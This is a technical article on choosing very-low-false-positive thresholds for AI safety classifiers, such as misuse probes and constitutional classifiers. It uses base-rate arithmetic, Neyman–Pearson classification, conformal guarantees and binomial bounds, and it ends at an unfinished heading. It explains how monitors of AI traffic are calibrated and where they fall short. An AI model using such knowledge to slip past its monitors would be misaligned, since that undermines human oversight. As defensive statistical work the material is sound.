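# Setting detector thresholds at very low false-positive rates: Neyman–Pearson and conformal methods for rare-event safety classifiers

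## What is controlled, and why must false alarms be so rare?

A safety classifier is a program that screens mostly innocent traffic, such as messages to an AI service, for the few items that are harmful, like a phishing email or a request for help with a cyber-attack. It usually gives each item a score, which is higher the more suspicious the item looks, and flags every item that scores above a fixed threshold. The service may then refuse the request, pass it to a slower and more expensive classifier, or send it to a human reviewer. The operator can change the threshold without retraining the classifier, and statisticians have studied how to choose it well. Neyman–Pearson classification caps the rate of one kind of error and minimizes the rate of the other. Conformal methods rank each new score among the scores of known harmless examples.

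*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical detector, which Google DeepMind built to detect cyber-misuse of its Gemini models. The detector is a probe, a small model that takes the internal activations of the monitored language model as input. A squashing function converts the probe's output to a number between 0 and 1. If that number exceeds the threshold, the service can intervene instead of letting the language model continue.

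A detector's threshold determines two rates. The false-positive rate (FPR), also called the type I error rate, is the probability that the detector flags a harmless item. The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the probability that it flags a harmful one. Raising the threshold lowers both, so the operator must choose which to fix. Operators in this field usually set a ceiling on the FPR, called the target rate α, and then look for the lowest threshold that keeps the FPR at or below α, since a lower threshold catches more harmful items.

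Finding that threshold requires a calibration set of harmless examples that were not used in training. Their scores show how high harmless traffic tends to score. The set needs no harmful examples, because the FPR is measured only on harmless items. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), a study of phishing filters, calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails and no phishing emails.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

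Suppose a service handles 10 million messages a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a detector catches 80% of the harmful ones. On an average day it correctly flags 80 messages. The number of false alarms depends almost entirely on the FPR. Precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, follows from the counts of correct flags and false alarms.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Precision |
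|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 100,000 | 80 | 0.08% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,000 | 80 | 7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 100 | 80 | 44% |

If a reviewer spends two minutes on each flagged message, the top row would take about 3,300 hours of work a day, or more than 400 full shifts. The bottom row would take six hours. Raising the detection rate would hardly help. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, catching all 100 harmful messages instead of 80 raises precision from 0.8% to 1%, while cutting the FPR tenfold raises it to 7%. Accuracy, the share of all items classified correctly, does not reveal the problem, because a detector that never flags anything is 99.999% accurate on this traffic but catches no harmful messages. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) makes the same point for events with a prevalence of 1%.

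The same arithmetic has a compact form. Write π for the prevalence (the share of items that are harmful), d for the detection rate and f for the FPR. Then

precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] × (d / f).

The ratio d/f is the likelihood ratio, and the rarer the harm, the higher this ratio must be to reach a given precision. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools for predicting violent re-offending, shows that at a prevalence of 1%, d/f must be at least 99 for at least half of flags to be correct. In the example above, the prevalence is 1 in 100,000, so d/f would have to be at least 99,999. With a detection rate of 80%, that requires an FPR of at most about 8 in a million. Even the bottom row of the table has a higher FPR than this, so its precision is below 50%.

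In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching about ten records, which puts the prevalence at 2 in 100,000. With perfect detection, an FPR of 1 in 100,000 would make two thirds of the alarms real, but at 1 in 1,000 only about 2% would be. He worried less about the hours spent on false alarms than about the security officer learning to ignore all alarms. He admitted that his prevalence was an assumption, but the conclusion holds even under large changes to it. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had FPRs of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions at 1 in 1,000.

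Part of the reason may be that common summaries of a detector's quality barely reflect its performance at very low FPRs. The AUROC, for example, is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a respectable-sounding AUROC of 0.879 for a detector of attacks on AI agents. But at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, when attacks were 2% of cases, its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the calculated precision falls to 0.4%. These figures imply an FPR near 20%.

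Precision is closer to what a reviewer experiences, but the FPR is easier to control because precision depends on how common attacks are as well as on the detector. Bista and colleagues' calibrated filter, a small fine-tuned language model, had a precision of 99.4% on a test set that was about half phishing and spam. When they reduced the phishing to 2% of the mail, precision dropped to 77.6% with the same filter and threshold. For this reason, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) cautions against precision figures from test sets with too many attacks, and recommends stating false positives in relation to the base rate so that a reader can see the workload. Attackers can also change the base rate overnight. For a given detector and threshold, the FPR depends only on harmless traffic, which every operator has plenty of.

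Missing the target FPR by a small amount can also add many false alarms. Bista and colleagues describe a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. An FPR of 1% sends roughly 500 legitimate emails to analysts every day. If the true rate is 1.5%, analysts receive about 750, and a test on a balanced sample would hardly show the difference.

### Reading the rate off unlabelled traffic

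The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the detector flags, harmful and harmless together. An item drawn at random is harmful with probability π, in which case the detector flags it with probability d; otherwise it is harmless, and the detector flags it with probability f. Adding the two routes gives

flag rate = π × d + (1 − π) × f.

Subtracting f from both sides leaves flag rate − f = π × (d − f). For any detector that flags harmful items more readily than harmless ones, the right-hand side is positive, and it can never be larger than π. So the flag rate is never below the FPR, and it exceeds it by at most the prevalence. An operator who sees a flag rate of 0.1%, and who believes that no more than 1 message in 100,000 is harmful, knows that the FPR lies between 0.099% and 0.1% without anyone having read a single message. (A flag rate measured on a sample carries sampling error on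 top of this.)

Developers of deployed safeguards rely on this, mostly without saying so. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's filters for chemical-weapons requests on 5,000 random conversations from the company's chat service. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and they counted the whole increase as false positives. Kramár and colleagues likewise treat random user traffic as harmless data. If such a sample includes a few malicious users, the estimated FPR will be slightly too high, which is the safe direction.

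The shortcut becomes less accurate as the FPR approaches the prevalence. In the bottom row of the table, the flag rate is 1.8 in 100,000 and the FPR is 1 in 100,000, so the bound is 80% too high. At an FPR of 1 in a million, the flag rate is nine times the FPR because most flags are correct. Below that point, measuring the detector's performance requires labels. The flag rate can also rise because attacks have become more common, and an operator who raises the threshold to bring it back down would let attacks through.

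### Messages, conversations and users

A rate of 1 in 10,000 means little until one knows what the 10,000 are. Suppose the FPR is 1 in 10,000 per message and a user sends 1,000 harmless messages over some months. If the detector's errors on those messages are independent, the chance that it flags the user at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 9.5%.

False alarms are probably not independent, because one person's messages tend to resemble one another. A nurse who asks about drug doses every day may set the detector off repeatedly, while most users never do. However false alarms cluster, the chance that a user gets at least one in 1,000 messages cannot exceed 1,000 × 0.0001 = 10%. If either all of the user's messages were flagged or none were, it would be only 0.01%. Where a single flag is enough to suspend an account, the rate per user is the one to cap. To guarantee a rate of 1 in 1,000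 per user at this volume, with no assumption about clustering, the operator would need a rate per message of 1 in a million.

Prevalence also depends on whether we count users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but 0.01% of messages do. A classifier with the same false-positive and false-negative rates on both would therefore have much higher precision on users than on messages.

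Published false-positive rates are easy to misread because they count different units. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026), on automatically written detection rules for security logs, reports rates between 0% and 0.5% in one set of tests and 7.7% in another. The low figures count each pairing of a rule with a log line, whereas the high one counts a prompt as a false positive if any rule fires on it. The harmless data also differed, and the 7.7% is 2 prompts out of 26. Axelsson's rate of 1 in 100,000 is per event of ten log records, which gives one false alarm a day at his imagined site. The same rate per record would give ten. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares its system's flag rate of 0.05% of queries with its predecessor's 0.38%, which Sharma and colleagues measured over conversations. Some of the improvement could come from the change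 of unit.

The FPR is also an average over whatever harmless items are in the traffic, and some are much harder to classify than others. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts in their tests, but 6.7% of harmless prompts about computer security, which resemble attacks. If these security prompts made up a tenth of the traffic, the overall rate would be 1.3%, nearly double the rate on ordinary prompts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reports the same pattern for several of its detectors and concludes that the mix of harmless cases matters as much to precision as prevalence does. A target rate is therefore incomplete without a stated unit and population.

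### What a guarantee can promise

Suppose the operator scores n harmless calibration examples and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The k-th smallest score is called the k-th order statistic, written T(k), so T(n) is the highest score. Neyman–Pearson and conformal methods typically use one of these values as the threshold. Their guarantees depend on an assumption about how the calibration examples relate to future messages.

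Conformal methods assume that calibration scores and live scores are exchangeable. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call a sequence of random variables exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Informally, someone who saw the scores shuffled could not tell which came from calibration and which from live traffic. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed log of messages, although those are not independent. Calibration data from January and live traffic from June may well not be exchangeable if users have changed their habits in between.

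If a new harmless message is exchangeable with the n calibration examples and no two scores tie, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. With 999 examples and the threshold at T(999), the new message scores highest, and so triggers a false alarm, with probability exactly 1 in 1,000. This is a finite-sample guarantee, meaning that it holds with just these 999 examples, whereas an asymptotic guarantee would hold only in the limit of ever more data. It does not depend on the detector's quality or the shape of its score distribution.

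That 1 in 1,000, however, is an average over the draw of the calibration set as well as over the new message. Statisticians call such a guarantee marginal. An operator draws one calibration set and may use the resulting threshold for months, over many millions of messages, so an average over other possible sets offers little reassurance. The true FPR at T(999) exceeds 1 in 1,000 whenever none of the 999 examples falls among the highest-scoring 0.1% of harmless traffic. For independent draws from a continuous score distribution, this happens with probability 0.999^999, or about 37%. In about 13.5% of cases, the true rate is more than double the target. Other calibration sets give rates below the target, which brings the average to 1 in 1,000. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains mathematically that the marginal guarantee fixes only the mean of a distribution, while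 the chance of a bad calibration set lies in its tail.

A calibration-conditional guarantee deals with the tail. The operator chooses a violation probability δ, say 5%, and the method ensures that

P(true FPR of the chosen threshold ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over draws of the calibration set. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain the difference by imagining many researchers, each with their own data. A marginal guarantee means that the method works on average across them, which may not satisfy any one of them, and in their experiments a large fraction of those with unlucky data got error rates that were systematically too high. A conditional guarantee means that the method works for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the researchers. The stronger promise has a price, which *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes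 as a loss of power: the correction makes the detector more reluctant to flag anything, and it misses more of the harmful items as a result.

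## Why does a threshold tuned on validation data miss its target?

The obvious way to set a threshold is to lower it until the detector flags a share α of the harmless examples in the validation data (labelled examples held back from training). That share, the empirical FPR, meets the target by construction, but the true FPR over all harmless traffic often exceeds the target. Tong, Feng and Li (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics*, demonstrated this with a simulation that had almost no other source of error.

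Tong and colleagues generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each, about half of them harmless. They drew the harmless points' scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the harmful points' scores from one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. They drew the scores directly, so there was no classifier to overfit. In each data set, they chose the lowest threshold with an empirical FPR of at most 5%, then used the known distribution to compute its true FPR. Only about half of the 1,000 thresholds had a true FPR below 5%.

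Cross-validation did no better. Averaging the FPR over five equal folds of the harmless points again gave thresholds of which only about half met the target. With no training involved, that average equals the FPR on all the points together. Cross-validation protects against a classifier that has memorized its training data, but the thresholds missed here because the 500 harmless points are a random sample, and the score that 5% of them exceed is rarely the score that 5% of all harmless traffic exceeds.

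A supplementary simulation tested another common practice, choosing the threshold from an ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the FPR as the threshold varies. Each curve used one data set to generate candidate thresholds and a second to estimate their error rates. Every chosen threshold had an FPR of at most 5% on the second data set, but about 30% had a true FPR above 5%.

### The distribution of the true rate

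We can calculate exactly how far a tuned threshold misses its target. Suppose the n harmless calibration scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution, and the operator sets the threshold at T(k), the k-th smallest, which leaves n − k scores above it. A score's tail share is the share of all harmless traffic that scores higher, so a threshold's true FPR is its tail share.

A random harmless message has a 10% chance of being in the top 10% of harmless traffic, a 1% chance of being in the top 1%, and so on. Its tail share is therefore uniform between 0 and 1. So the tail shares of the n calibration examples behave like n random points on that interval, however good or bad the detector is. High scores have small tail shares, so T(k), with n − k scores above it, has the (n − k + 1)-th smallest. For this tail share to equal some value f, one point must land at f, n − k points below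 it and k − 1 points above it. Counting the ways in which this can happen gives the density

n! / [(n − k)! (k − 1)!] × f^(n−k) × (1 − f)^(k−1),

which is the density of a Beta distribution:

true FPR of T(k) ~ Beta(n − k + 1, k).

Bates and colleagues use the same Beta law, which they credit to earlier work. If some scores tie, the law becomes a conservative bound, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. The independence assumption matters more, because a calibration set with many messages from a few users will usually give a wider spread than the law predicts.

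The mean follows from the ranking argument of the previous section, since n − k + 1 of the n + 1 places open to a new harmless score lie above T(k). Hence

mean = (n − k + 1) / (n + 1),

standard deviation = √[ (n − k + 1) k / ((n + 1)² (n + 2)) ].

For the chance of missing the target, Tong and colleagues use a counting argument. Let q be the score that exactly a share α of harmless traffic exceeds. The true FPR of T(k) is above α when T(k) lies below q, and this happens when at most n − k calibration scores lie above q. Each score has probability α of landing there, so

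P(true FPR > α) = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ n − k).

A tuned threshold leaves nα scores above it, rounded down to a whole number. The right-hand side is then the probability that a binomial count is no higher than roughly its own mean. This probability is about one half. With around 500 harmless points and a target of 5%, it is between about 47% and 55%, depending on the rounding, so the simulation's result was to be expected.

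### Ten false alarms in ten thousand

If an operator has 10,000 harmless examples and a target FPR of 1 in 1,000, tuning leaves 10 scores above the threshold. Then k = 9,990, and the true FPR follows a Beta(11, 9990) distribution. Its mean is 11/10,001, or about 1.1 in 1,000, which is 10% over the target. The true FPR has about a 58% chance of exceeding the target.

The spread in the true false-positive rate matters more than the bias. The standard deviation is 0.33 in 1,000, nearly a third of the mean. One calibration set in 20 gives a true rate above 1.7 in 1,000. On the service with 10 million messages a day, that would mean about 17,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. Another one in 20 gives a rate below 0.62 in 1,000, and the detector then misses harmful messages that a lower threshold would have caught within the target. The operator cannot tell from the calibration data which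 case applies, because exactly 10 of the 10,000 scores lie above the threshold in every case.

Both families of methods address this by choosing a different k. Conformal methods bring the mean false-positive rate down to α, and the Neyman–Pearson method leaves only a small chance that the rate exceeds α.

Ten thousand examples may sound like plenty, but the relative error depends on how many of them lie above the threshold. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives

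√[ k / ((n − k + 1)(n + 2)) ] ≈ 1 / √(n − k + 1) ≈ 1 / √(nα),

where the last step assumes that nα is not too small. The quantity nα is the number of false alarms that a detector exactly on target would be expected to raise in the calibration set. The table applies the Beta law to tuned thresholds, with 10,000 examples throughout.

| Target α | Scores above the threshold | Mean true FPR | Standard deviation, relative to the mean | Chance of exceeding α | Chance of exceeding 1.5 × α |
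|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 1.001 × α | 3% | 51% | negligible |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1.01 × α | 10% | 53% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1.1 × α | 30% | 58% | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 × α | 71% | 74% | 56% |

In the first row, a tuned threshold misses the target about half the time, but by too little for most operators to care. In the last row, the true rate averages twice the target. The row for 1 in 1,000 would look almost the same with 100,000 examples and a target of 1 in 10,000, or with a million examples and a target of 1 in 100,000, because about 10 scores lie above the threshold in each case. With only 10,000 examples, this approach cannot reliably meet a target of 1 in 100,000. Even a threshold at the highest score has a mean FPR of about 1 in 10,000 and exceeds the target about 90% of the time.

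Bates and colleagues illustrate the same effect with 1,600 calibration examples. They say the true FPR is very unlikely to exceed 12% when the target is 10%, but that it is still quite possible for it to exceed 1.5% when the target is 1%. Under the Beta law, these probabilities are about 0.5% and 3%.

### Why additive bounds are useless here

An operator might instead keep the empirical rate and add a safety margin. Textbook inequalities supply one. Hoeffding's inequality implies that, for a threshold fixed in advance, the true FPR exceeds the empirical FPR by more than

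√[ ln(1/δ) / (2n) ]

with probability at most δ. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality covers all thresholds at once, so it still holds if the operator picks one after looking at the data. Its usual two-sided form has ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ).

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, apply the DKW inequality to a safety detector. Their detector learns from safe examples only and flags inputs whose internal activations in the language model look unusual. For deployment, they propose setting the threshold from m fresh safe examples so that at most a share q of them score above it. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true FPR is then at most

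q + √[ ln(2/δ) / (2m) ].

The guarantee holds even when scores are tied. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.014. At an FPR of 5%, where Chen and colleagues report their detection rates, the guaranteed bound is 6.4%, which is still informative. For a target of 1 in 10,000, the added term is more than a hundred times the target, so the FPR is only guaranteed to be below about 1.4%. Shrinking the term to 1 in 10,000 would take about 184 million safe examples, and the term alone would still equal the target.

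Hoeffding's margin is wide because it is the same for every true rate p, including p = 1/2, where sampling error is largest. The standard deviation of an empirical rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for n = 10,000 examples is 0.005 at p = 1/2 but only 0.0001 at p = 1 in 10,000. A detector that flags one harmless message in 10,000 therefore gets a margin suited to one that flags half of them. The DKW inequality has the same weakness because its margin also has to hold in the middle of the score distribution.

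*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) gives both an additive recipe and a condition based on the binomial distribution. The additive recipe needs substantially more than −ln δ / (2ε²) examples, where ε is the target error rate. With δ = 0.05, this lower bound is about 600 examples for a target of 5% and about 150 million for a target of 1 in 10,000.

### The exact binomial bound

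The binomial distribution gives a margin that shrinks with the FPR. Suppose a detector with a fixed threshold flags x of n harmless examples. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the FPR at which the probability of x or fewer flags is δ; at any higher FPR, so few flags would be less likely. The bound is also the 1 − δ quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x), the distribution derived above for the FPR of a threshold with x calibration scores above it. The bound therefore also applies to a threshold set at T(n − x), provided the operator chose x beforehand.

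The next table compares the two bounds for 10,000 harmless examples and δ = 0.05.

| False alarms observed | Empirical FPR | Exact binomial upper bound | DKW upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.03% | 1.36% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.047% | 1.37% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.17% | 1.46% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.18% | 2.36% |
| 500 | 5% | 5.37% | 6.36% |

At a 5% false-positive rate, the choice of bound makes a modest difference. But when the validation data contain one false alarm or none, the DKW bound is about 30 to 45 times as high as the exact bound.

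When a test on n harmless examples produces no false alarms, the exact 95% upper bound on the FPR is about 3/n. This "rule of three" holds because a detector with an FPR of p produces no false alarms in n examples with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, since ln 20 ≈ 3. Zero false alarms in 10,000 examples therefore support a claim that the FPR is at most about 3 in 10,000, and a claim of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 examples with no false alarms. The familiar interval based on the normal distribution is useless here. Its width depends on the observed rate, so zero false alarms give a width of zero, as if the FPR were known to be exactly zero.

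The exact bound covers one threshold chosen in advance. An operator who wants to compare many thresholds and then pick one needs a bound that holds for all of them together, but it need not have the same width everywhere. Bates and colleagues build one from the generalized Simes inequality, which is tightest among the highest scores. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.1, it bounds the FPR of a threshold at the highest score by 0.0046. The exact bound for that threshold alone is 0.0023, so covering all thresholds costs a factor of two. The DKW inequality gives about 0.04 for the same threshold. (The paper puts this figure above 0.1, but its own formula gives 0.04.)

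## What does the Neyman–Pearson method do?

The Neyman–Pearson method treats the choice of a detector as an optimization problem with a constraint:

maximize the detection rate, subject to FPR ≤ α.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this problem in 1933 for hypothesis tests, where the statistician knows the distributions of harmless and harmful items. An operator has only samples from them. The classifier version therefore picks a threshold somewhat higher than the tuned one, so that the true FPR exceeds α with probability at most δ.

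### The likelihood-ratio rule

Let p0(x) be the probability density of an item x in harmless traffic, and p1(x) its density in harmful traffic. Flagging the items near x adds to the FPR in proportion to p0(x) and to the detection rate in proportion to p1(x). An operator with a fixed budget of false alarms should therefore start with the items where the ratio

L(x) = p1(x) / p0(x)

is highest, and work downwards until the budget runs out.

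Let C be the cut-off that the likelihood ratio L(x) of a harmless item exceeds with probability exactly α. The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that flagging x when L(x) > C gives the highest detection rate possible with an FPR of at most α.

The proof is short. Let φ*(x) be 1 if this rule flags x and 0 if it does not, and let φ(x) be the same for any competing rule with an FPR of at most α. For every x,

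[φ*(x) − φ(x)] × [p1(x) − C × p0(x)] ≥ 0.

Where the second bracket is positive, φ* equals 1, so the first bracket cannot be negative. Where the second is negative, φ* equals 0, so the first cannot be positive. Integrating over all x gives

detection rate of φ* − detection rate of φ ≥ C × (α − FPR of φ) ≥ 0,

which proves the lemma. If many items share the same ratio, there may be no C that gives exactly α. The best rule then flags items at the cut-off at random, just often enough to bring the FPR up to α.

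Tong (2013), in *A Plug-in Approach to Neyman-Pearson Classification*, points out that the probability that x is harmful, πL(x) / [πL(x) + 1 − π], always rises with L(x). Thresholding a perfect estimate of that probability is therefore the same as thresholding L(x), so an operator can train a classifier in the ordinary way and then adjust only the threshold. Real scores are imperfect estimates, so the lemma does not guarantee that they are optimal. For a given score, the best threshold is still the lowest one that keeps the FPR at or below α.

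The lemma also shows a weakness in detectors that learn only from harmless examples and flag whatever looks unusual. Such a detector thresholds p0(x), which matches the optimal rule only if harmful items are spread evenly over the space of possible items. Tong considers the approach inappropriate when harmful items are spread very unevenly. Attacks written to resemble ordinary requests are one example of such an uneven spread.

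### Total error, costs or a fixed rate

Most training methods are designed to minimize total error, the share of all items that the classifier gets wrong. The ideal rule for that goal flags x when it is more likely harmful than not, that is, when L(x) > (1 − π)/π. Tong and colleagues compare this rule with the Neyman–Pearson rule on the distributions from their simulation, where harmless scores have mean 0, harmful scores have mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. If half of all items are harmful, the total-error rule puts the threshold at 1, with an FPR of 16%. The Neyman–Pearson rule for α = 5% raises the threshold to 1.65, which lowers the detection rate from 84% to 64%.

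The difference is much larger when harm is rare. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the total-error threshold for the same two distributions is about 6.8, and the detector catches roughly one harmful message in a million. Flagging messages that score lower would raise the total error, because each is more likely to be harmless than harmful. The Neyman–Pearson threshold for α = 1 in 1,000 is 3.09 at any prevalence, and at that threshold the detector catches 14% of harmful messages.

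Cost-sensitive learning is the main alternative. It assigns a cost to each kind of error and minimizes the expected cost, which leads to flagging x when

L(x) > [(1 − π) / π] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

If the operator knows the costs and the prevalence, no rule has a lower expected cost than the cost-sensitive one. Its cut-off also falls when attacks become more common, as it should, whereas the cut-off set by a fixed α does not change with prevalence. At a given prevalence, choosing α amounts to choosing a cost ratio. In the example, α = 1 in 1,000 corresponds to a cut-off of C ≈ 65. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, a cost-sensitive operator would pick the same cut-off if a miss cost about 1,500 times as much as a false alarm. An operator who finds that ratio unreasonable should reconsider α.

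Fixing α avoids the need to agree on costs, which people often cannot do. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, add that in fields such as medical diagnosis a cost-benefit analysis may be morally unacceptable. Few people would agree on the cost of one missed request for help with a chemical weapon, but a review team can say how many flags it can read in a day. The cost-sensitive rule also needs the prevalence, which operators seldom know well, and Tong and colleagues note that it gives no probabilistic guarantee on either error rate.

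### From hypothesis tests to classifiers

By Tong's account, Cannon and colleagues started the theory of Neyman–Pearson classification in 2002, and Scott and Nowak developed it in 2005. Their method, empirical risk minimization, takes a fixed family of classifiers, keeps those whose empirical FPR is at most α plus some slack, and chooses the one that misses the fewest harmful training examples. With high probability, the true FPR is then at most α plus a larger slack. Tong objected that a good classifier's true FPR should be at most α itself.

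Rigollet and Tong had done this in 2011, but only for smoothed substitutes for the two error rates. Their counterexamples for the original rates show that, loosely speaking, empirical risk minimization cannot keep the true FPR below α with high probability and also guarantee that the detection rate approaches the best possible.

Tong turned to the lemma itself. His plug-in method estimates p0 and p1 from data, divides one estimate by the other, and thresholds the result. To set the threshold, it takes n further harmless examples and finds the lowest value at which their empirical FPR is at most α − d, where

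d = 2 √[ 2 (ln(2en) + ln(2/δ)) / n ].

This keeps the true FPR at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ, but the additive margin d has the weakness described in the previous section. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, d is about 0.108, so no threshold qualifies for any target below 10.8%. A target of 1 in 1,000 would require about 196 million examples. Density estimation is another obstacle. Tong, Xia and colleagues judge the method of limited practical value unless the features are few and the sample is large, but a probe may take thousands of activations as input.

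### The umbrella algorithm

Tong and colleagues avoided both density estimates and additive margins. Their umbrella algorithm works with any classification method that outputs a score, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks. It has five steps:

1. Split the harmless examples at random into two halves.
2. Train the classifier on one half together with all the harmful examples.
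3. Score the n harmless examples in the other half and sort the scores, T(1) ≤ … ≤ T(n).
4. For each rank k, compute v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j), summing from j = k to n. Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n.
5. Take the smallest k with v(k) ≤ δ, and flag every new item that scores above T(k).

v(k) is an upper bound on the probability that the true FPR of T(k) exceeds α. It falls as k rises, so step 5 finds the lowest of the n scores that keeps this bound at or below δ, which gives the highest detection rate within the permitted risk. If even v(n) = (1 − α)^n is above δ, the calibration set is too small, and the algorithm returns no threshold.

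The previous section derived the same probability, written as P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ n − k), for scores that never tie. To allow for ties, let F(t) be the share of harmless traffic that scores t or lower, and let q be the lowest score for which F(q) ≥ 1 − α. The true FPR of T(k), which is 1 − F(T(k)), still exceeds α exactly when T(k) is below q, which happens exactly when at least k of the n scores are below q. But each harmless score now has a probability of at most 1 − α, rather than exactly 1 − α, of being below q. The binomial sum v(k) is therefore an upper bound on the probability that the true FPR exceeds α, and the algorithm may be more conservative than necessary.

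The proof holds regardless of what the harmful examples are or how good the classifier is. It requires that the held-out scores be independent draws from the distribution of future harmless traffic, and that the classifier was not trained on the held-out examples. Tong and colleagues list the first requirement as a limitation of the algorithm.

As an example of choosing k, the table gives v(k) and the mean true FPR for several thresholds, with 10,000 harmless calibration examples and a target FPR of 1 in 1,000.

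| Calibration scores above the threshold | Probability that the true FPR exceeds 1 in 1,000 | Mean true FPR, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (tuned threshold) | 58% | 1.1 |
| 6 | 13% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 6.7% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2.9% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0% | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.005% | 0.1 |

With δ = 5%, the algorithm chooses k = 9,996, which leaves four scores above the threshold. The mean true FPR is about 5 in 10,000, half the permitted rate. On the service with 10 million messages a day, that is about 5,000 false alarms a day on average, where 10,000 are permitted. One calibration set in 20 gives a true rate below 2 in 10,000. The threshold is this conservative partly because k must be a whole number. Leaving five scores above the threshold would raise the chance of exceeding the permitted rate above 5%, and leaving four lowers it to 2.9%.

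Lowering the FPR also lowers the detection rate, by an amount that depends on the detector. Suppose harmful scores have mean 4 instead of 2, again with a standard deviation of 1. Halving the FPR from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 10,000 then lowers the detection rate from 82% to 76%. For the weaker detector, with mean 2, it falls from 14% to 10%, a much larger relative loss.

Tong and colleagues measured this trade-off on gene-expression data from 498 samples of neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. They aimed to limit how often high-risk patients were labelled as lower-risk, with α and δ both set to 10%. They compared the umbrella algorithm with a threshold tuned on the training data.

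| Classifier | Capped error, tuned | Capped error, umbrella | Other error, tuned | Other error, umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized logistic regression | 20.5% | 4.5% | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| Random forest | 53.2% | 5.1% | 0.3% | 12.9% |
| Naive Bayes | 10.9% | 1.9% | 18.3% | 76.3% |

The random forest's tuned threshold probably missed the target so badly because the forest had memorized its training data. The umbrella algorithm brought the average capped error below 10% for all three classifiers, but with naive Bayes the other error rose to 76%, so a classifier can meet a guarantee on one error rate and still be close to useless.

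### Guarantees on the detection rate

The umbrella algorithm does not guarantee a minimum detection rate, and Tong and colleagues explain that no method can without assumptions about the data. If harmful and harmless items had identical distributions, any detector's detection rate would equal its FPR.

Theorists who do make assumptions try to prove what they call an NP oracle inequality. This is a pair of statements that hold together with high probability. The true FPR is at most α, and the detection rate falls short of the ideal likelihood-ratio rule by an amount that shrinks to zero as the samples grow. Tong proved one for his plug-in method, assuming smooth densities and two conditions on the harmless items near the ideal cut-off C:

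- The margin assumption limits how many harmless items have a ratio close to C. Small errors in the estimated ratio then change the decision on few items.
- The detection condition requires that there be enough harmless items close to C, on both sides. Without them, the sample hardly reveals where the cut-off should be.

The detection condition is a problem at very low false-positive rates. Only a share α of harmless traffic scores above the cut-off, so at a target of 1 in 100,000 there is almost no harmless data on that side for estimating where the cut-off should be.

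Tong, Xia and colleagues proved an oracle inequality for the umbrella algorithm combined with a sparse linear classifier, assuming that both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix. Their theorem requires at least 4/(αδ) held-out harmless examples, which is 80,000 for a target of 1 in 1,000 and δ = 5%. The part of the bound due to the threshold shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving that part takes 16 times as many examples. They could derive the detection condition from simpler assumptions only when the ideal rule depends on at most two features. Results like these are a reason to expect the method to work well given enough data, but an operator has to measure a detector's actual detection rate on harmful examples.

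### NP-ROC bands

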